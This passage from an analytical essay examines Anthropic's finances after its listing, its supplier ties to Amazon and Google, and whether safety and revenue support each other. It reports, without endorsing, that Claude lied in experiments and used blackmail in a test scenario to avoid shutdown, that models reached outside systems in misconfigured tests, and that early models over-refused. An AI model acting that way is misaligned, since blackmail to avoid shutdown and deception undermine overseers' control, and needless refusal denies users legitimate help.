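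His comparison helps only partly, because the $131 billion and the money from the two share sales come to about $238 billion, a little over a quarter of the commitments. Future customers and investors have to provide the rest and cover Anthropic's other costs. Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital said before the listing that Anthropic would have to grow substantially to meet its commitments. Even its present revenue would not be enough unless the payments were spread over many years, as some are.

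### Can suppliers constrain a company without votes?

As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, Lina Khan opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In November 2026 she said that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. The concern is that the two companies could influence Anthropic and that they have less reason to compete hard with a company they own so much of.

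Regulators have been milder. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed both partnerships in 2024 and did not open an in-depth investigation of either. It found that Amazon's deal fell outside its merger rules because Anthropic's British business was too small, and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission's staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive information and make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Both authorities finished before Amazon and Google made their largest investments, so the findings are weak evidence about the companies' stakes, which were worth about $308 billion at the offering price.

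Class N shares carry no votes, so Amazon and Google cannot use them to elect directors or win a shareholder resolution. But as suppliers, they could still put pressure on Anthropic by withholding computing capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested.

Anthropic is also constrained by what it owes Amazon and Google, which is at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and at least about $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, the payments come to about $27.5 billion a year, or 40% of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic kept a new model off the market for a year because it seemed dangerous, it would have less to sell but would still owe the money.

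Google's conditional funding could add to that pressure. Google can link the money to revenue, so a decision that slowed sales might also reduce Anthropic's financing. Outsiders can't tell how likely this is while the targets remain secret. But Anthropic's directors would know the targets when they discussed a delay, so Google could affect the discussion without a vote.

Anthropic has some bargaining power with its suppliers. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to assign work among them, so it could move some jobs if a supplier became difficult. Amazon would also hurt itself by withholding chips, since it would put at risk a stake worth about $161 billion, a very large customer and a product its other cloud customers want. Google has similar reasons to keep Anthropic supplied, though it has more to gain than Amazon if customers switch from Claude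 to Google's models.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud providers. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases capacity from outside partners, who find the land and power and manage the data centres. This brings in other creditors, including Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

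## Her case that safety and revenue support each other

Anthropic can meet commitments of that size only if its sales keep growing, so it matters whether caution helps or hurts sales. Daniela Amodei has mostly argued that it helps. In her view, businesses prefer safe products, so a careful company wins customers, earns the money to build better models and pushes its rivals to be careful too. In 2026 she also began to discuss cases where caution loses money, and said that the company then puts its mission first.

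### Do customers pay for safety?

In December 2025, Steven Levy, WIRED's editor at large, interviewed Daniela Amodei on stage. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she told him, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She said companies were building everyday tasks around AI. She asked why a company that knew one product invented fewer facts and produced less harmful content would go to a competitor that scored lower.

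The first remark doesn't show that safety increases sales, though hardly anyone would dispute it. Nobody asks for a more expensive car either, but people still buy expensive cars. The commercial value of safety depends on how much speed, capability or money customers would give up for a safer model, and her remarks suggest that capability comes first. In the transcript of the interview, WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025), she says businesses often choose Claude because the models are great, and calls the commitment to safety "the other reason". Figma and Microsoft, two customers whose reasons are public, chose Claude for the quality of its work.

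The best figures supporting her case come from Menlo Ventures, which has a financial interest in Anthropic as an investor. In its 2024 survey of 600 corporate technology buyers, security and safety came top among the reasons for changing models, at 46%, followed by price at 44% and performance at 42%. Those gaps are too small to rank the reasons. The survey answer also combines security with safety. A bank that worries about security mainly wants its customers' records kept secret, and may have no view on whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

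The difference between harm to customers and harm to other people limits her argument more than any survey result does. When Claude invents a legal precedent, the law firm using it suffers, so the firm has a reason to pay for a model that does this less. If Claude helped somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be Anthropic customers. Customers therefore have much less reason to pay for protection against such dangers, even though these are a large part of why the founders set up the company.

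Customers might still leave a supplier after a disaster. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it could lose enterprise customers after a safety lapse, and discloses that its models reached outside systems during misconfigured tests. The threat of losing business gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prevent public accidents that people would trace to Claude, but less reason to prevent harm that is slow or hard to attribute.

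Safety can also make a product worse. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, Daniela told CNBC that the previous model would sometimes "over-refuse" because the company had tried so hard to make it harmless. A programmer who asks how to kill a process (stop a program) doesn't want a warning about violence. Moconomy's transcript of the 2026 Bloomberg interview similarly describes the early models as "a little bit nanny-ish" and compares the researchers' task to tuning a dial. It credits these lines to Dario, but its speaker labels are unreliable.

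More capable models have eased this problem because they are better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. In January 2026, Daniela went further and told Sixth Street that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training Claude on written ethical principles, had improved both Claude's overall intelligence and the ethics of its answers, though she gave no figures. If she is right, some safety work requires no trade-off for customers, which is a better argument than the claim that customers choose products for their safety.

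### The crash tests

Levy also asked about Anthropic's habit of publishing alarming results. Claude had lied in the company's experiments, and in one invented scenario it resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Levy thought sharing such findings was admirable, but wondered whether the company should slow down.

Daniela compared the experiments to a car company's crash tests. Film of a dummy flying through a windscreen looks terrible, but it shows the manufacturer where to put the airbags, and a buyer who hears about the improvement may trust the car more. Levy objected, according to WIRED's transcript, that "the car didn't throw the dummy". He had a point, because a crash test measures how well a car protects people in a collision, whereas in the blackmail experiment the product itself misbehaved.

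Buyers can also compare cars, because independent organisations crash-test many makes in the same way and publish the ratings. Anthropic designs many of its own experiments and decides what to publish, and a rival may run different ones or publish less. A customer who reads that Claude attempted blackmail can't easily tell whether Claude is worse than its competitors or Anthropic is more candid, so a company could lose sales by being candid.

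Anthropic's growth suggests that candour about AI's risks hasn't hurt it much, but doesn't show that candour helped. It has done the company some political harm. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Daniela rejected the charge, and told Levy that Anthropic talks about the risks because people will get the benefits of AI only if somebody makes those risks manageable.

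### The race to the top

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's name for the idea that a successful safe company can lead the rest of the industry to follow its example. Dario was already using it in TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024). Daniela's version relies more on markets. She told Levy that Anthropic was setting something like minimum safety standards "just by what we are putting into the economy", and that the race was "still quite effective" even though the administration had played down safety.

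She gave Sixth Street two examples. The first was that large companies chose Claude partly for its guardrails, the limits on what it will do, so competitors had to offer guardrails too. The second was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which her co-founder Chris Olah helped to pioneer. Candidates for Anthropic's interpretability team were also talking to its competitors, and told them that a similar team would make them more attractive employers. Competitors then started their own teams.

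Both stories are plausible, but she named no customer or competitor, and other causes could explain the same events. Any company selling to banks would have needed guardrails eventually. Olah had led interpretability work at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic, so at least one rival already knew about the field.

A policy Anthropic published in September 2023 is a better example, though she didn't mention it. It required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. The timing makes it likely that Anthropic had some influence, though governments were also pressing AI companies for commitments at the time. OpenAI took the opposite approach to Anthropic on advertising. Rivals seem most willing to copy Anthropic when customers, recruits or officials ask them to, and least willing when they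 would have to give up a source of income.

### What the revenue is for

Daniela has often said that building leading models is expensive. She told Levy in December 2025 that training them was "very capital intensive". In June 2026 she gave much the same reason for selling shares (TechCrunch, *Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts*, 2026).

The claim that safety research needs those models comes mainly from her brother. Dario told TIME in 2024 that the dangers of AI are "an empirical question", which Anthropic can answer only by building powerful systems and studying them. Mythos gives this some support, since Dario said its ability to find security flaws was a particularly large jump, and researchers could hardly have measured that jump on a weaker model. But the argument only justifies having models near the frontier. It doesn't establish how fast Anthropic should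 advance the frontier, or how much of the $33 billion it earned in nine months should go to safety research.

Dario also wants commercial success because a company that is ahead can be more careful. He told Chang that Anthropic's commercial lead let it "move the dial even further toward being careful", and that holding back Mythos would have been very hard for a company that was behind. This may be the most persuasive link between revenue and safety either of them has described. It also implies that Anthropic would become less careful if it fell behind.

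The computing contracts count against her case, since Anthropic owes the money even if it holds a model back. In the interview that McDowell published, Daniela told the Stanford audience that buying capacity so far ahead was "a calculated bet" that the industry could lose.

### When caution costs money

In the same interview she said that safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment" until pretty recently. She said the new tension "is about time," because models are improving so quickly that Anthropic may need to hold one back while it works out the risks. Better training could fix the problem she had described in 2024, a model that refused too much, but it would not remove the one she described in 2026, because customers want the model before the company has finished checking it.

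The tension between safety and revenue is older than she suggested. Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude by a few months, according to the Bloomberg interview. In February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, senior members of the company's safety team warned Dario that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help make biological weapons. Anthropic was rushing to keep up with its competitors at the time, Bloomberg Businessweek reported.

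Mythos was the first case in which Daniela spoke openly about a conflict between safety and sales. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before hackers had a similar tool. Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone, according to CEOInterviews' summary of an interview with Dario. Daniela said at Stanford that all of the company's customers would love to use the model, and that refusing them was "uncomfortable". At such moments, she said, "we just come back to the mission".

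Dario told Chang that withholding Mythos had "hurt us enormously commercially", but gave no figure. Revenue still grew by 144% that quarter, the fastest rate in the company's published figures, so the loss isn't visible in the accounts. It may still have been large compared with what Anthropic could have earned. But Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing users at busy hours, so it might not have been able to offer Mythos to everyone. The restriction was also fairly short, as in June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use.

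Some people suspected that the restricted release of Mythos was really marketing, and Chang asked the siblings about this. Early users called Mythos a "super weapon", which was striking publicity. A decision can be both prudent and good publicity, so the publicity doesn't prove bad faith, but it makes Mythos weaker evidence of sacrifice than the siblings suggest.

The dispute with the Pentagon brought less obvious benefits. In 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract, and OpenAI, Google and xAI also won defence work. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to AI Directory's summary of Financial Times reporting. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, which sued in March 2026.

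The contract was worth little more than a day's sales at the third quarter's rate. The larger danger was that other customers would follow the government, and in April the company said that billions were at stake, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it will put AI risks ‘on the table’* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, reports that some investors complained that Dario ignored even experienced technology executives on threats as serious as this one. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Because these investors were complaining about the cost, their accounts are better evidence of a sacrifice than the account of the person who made it.

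Daniela was more conciliatory. In June 2026 she said she had been "very impressed" by how productively Anthropic had worked with the administration, and that this cooperation was the "much bigger story", according to CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on national security*. She also said the company's values and its commitment to national security were both long-standing. As president she has to reassure customers, so she would naturally stress the cooperation, but we can learn little from the remark about what she would give up for the two exceptions.

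The financial effect of the most recent case is the hardest to estimate. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He said no incident had prompted this.

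Existing models stay on sale, so the cost is the revenue a newer one would have added, which Anthropic has not estimated publicly. The benefit may be small too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which helps to explain why the effect is so small.

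These decisions partly support Daniela's claim about the mission. Anthropic turned down business, but it did so while it was growing fast or had a lot of cash, and it has not yet had to choose between a safety measure and paying its bills.

### Commercial pressure

Dario has been blunter than his sister about the tension between safety and revenue. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that it made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do", as Fortune (2026) reported. Weeks earlier, Daniela had told Sixth Street that safety features drove demand. Both can be true of different safety work, since a guardrail may win a contract while months of testing delay a launch. But Dario probably wouldn't have described safety work this way if he thought it nearly always raised revenue.

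Later that month Anthropic loosened its safety policy, dropping a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. This was close to the opposite of a race to the top, because its rivals' behaviour had weakened Anthropic's commitment. The company took much the same position in its S-1. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

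The delay a month later went further than one would expect from that reading, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors. But the delay was voluntary and lasted six weeks, which made it easier to reverse than a standing promise.

### Is Anthropic speeding up the race?

Some of the company's harshest critics come from the movement that worries most about dangerous AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the split had become acrimonious by the time of the listing. The critics' case starts with the founders' work at OpenAI, where Dario's team pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 as large as it could. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders, not including Daniela, helped write a paper showing how predictably language models improve with more data and computing. Other companies could use that result as a guide. The founders then left and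 started another company that competed to build the strongest models. In the critics' view, all this sped up AI progress, and the time lost outweighs anything Anthropic has done for safety since.

The usual reply is that others would have built these systems anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Critics answer that Google's executives did not spend heavily on language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, which suggests that progress was less inevitable than it looked. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the time Anthropic was holding back its first Claude, which is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic started the commercial race.

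Her argument is less helpful against later criticism. When Levy raised Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was damaging start-ups, Daniela replied that the company had one of the most consistent records of developing the most powerful models in the industry, and was probably "helping to fuel a lot of the AI innovation". She meant this as a defence, but critics object to Anthropic precisely because it fuels AI development. Whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on how much it has changed its rivals' behaviour compared with how much it has hurried them, and nobody has measured either well.

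Mowshowitz objects more narrowly that Anthropic plays down the danger in its S-1. He found that the filing mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, only briefly and in the passive voice. He also thinks the company understates how much it would give up for safety. Yet by his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

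Lawyers write these filings in a standard form, and investors can read Dario's much longer warnings elsewhere. That excuses the style, but not understating what safety might cost shareholders. If a car company gains trust by publishing its crash tests, as Daniela argues, Anthropic should have been at least as frank with investors as with customers.

### Billionaires judging the trade-off

At the offering price, Daniela's shares were worth about $20 billion. Delaying a model could cost her and each of the other founders a large sum, and people are poor judges when their own money is at stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If she fulfills that pledge, she will keep about $4 billion at that price.

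The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, so they give outsiders little assurance. Even if the pledges were binding, the founders would still have an interest in a high share price, because it would mean more money for the charities. A founder who wanted to do as much good as possible with the money could convince herself that the donations justified a risky launch.

However, greed may distort her judgement less than the sums suggest, because the difference between $4 billion and $2 billion would hardly change how anyone lives. Pride in the company and loyalty to colleagues of many years may distort it more, and she couldn't give those away as she could money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists partly to guard against such distortions, since its trustees have no shares to protect. But they don't approve launches, and by the time they could replace enough directors to stop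 one, customers would probably already be using the model.
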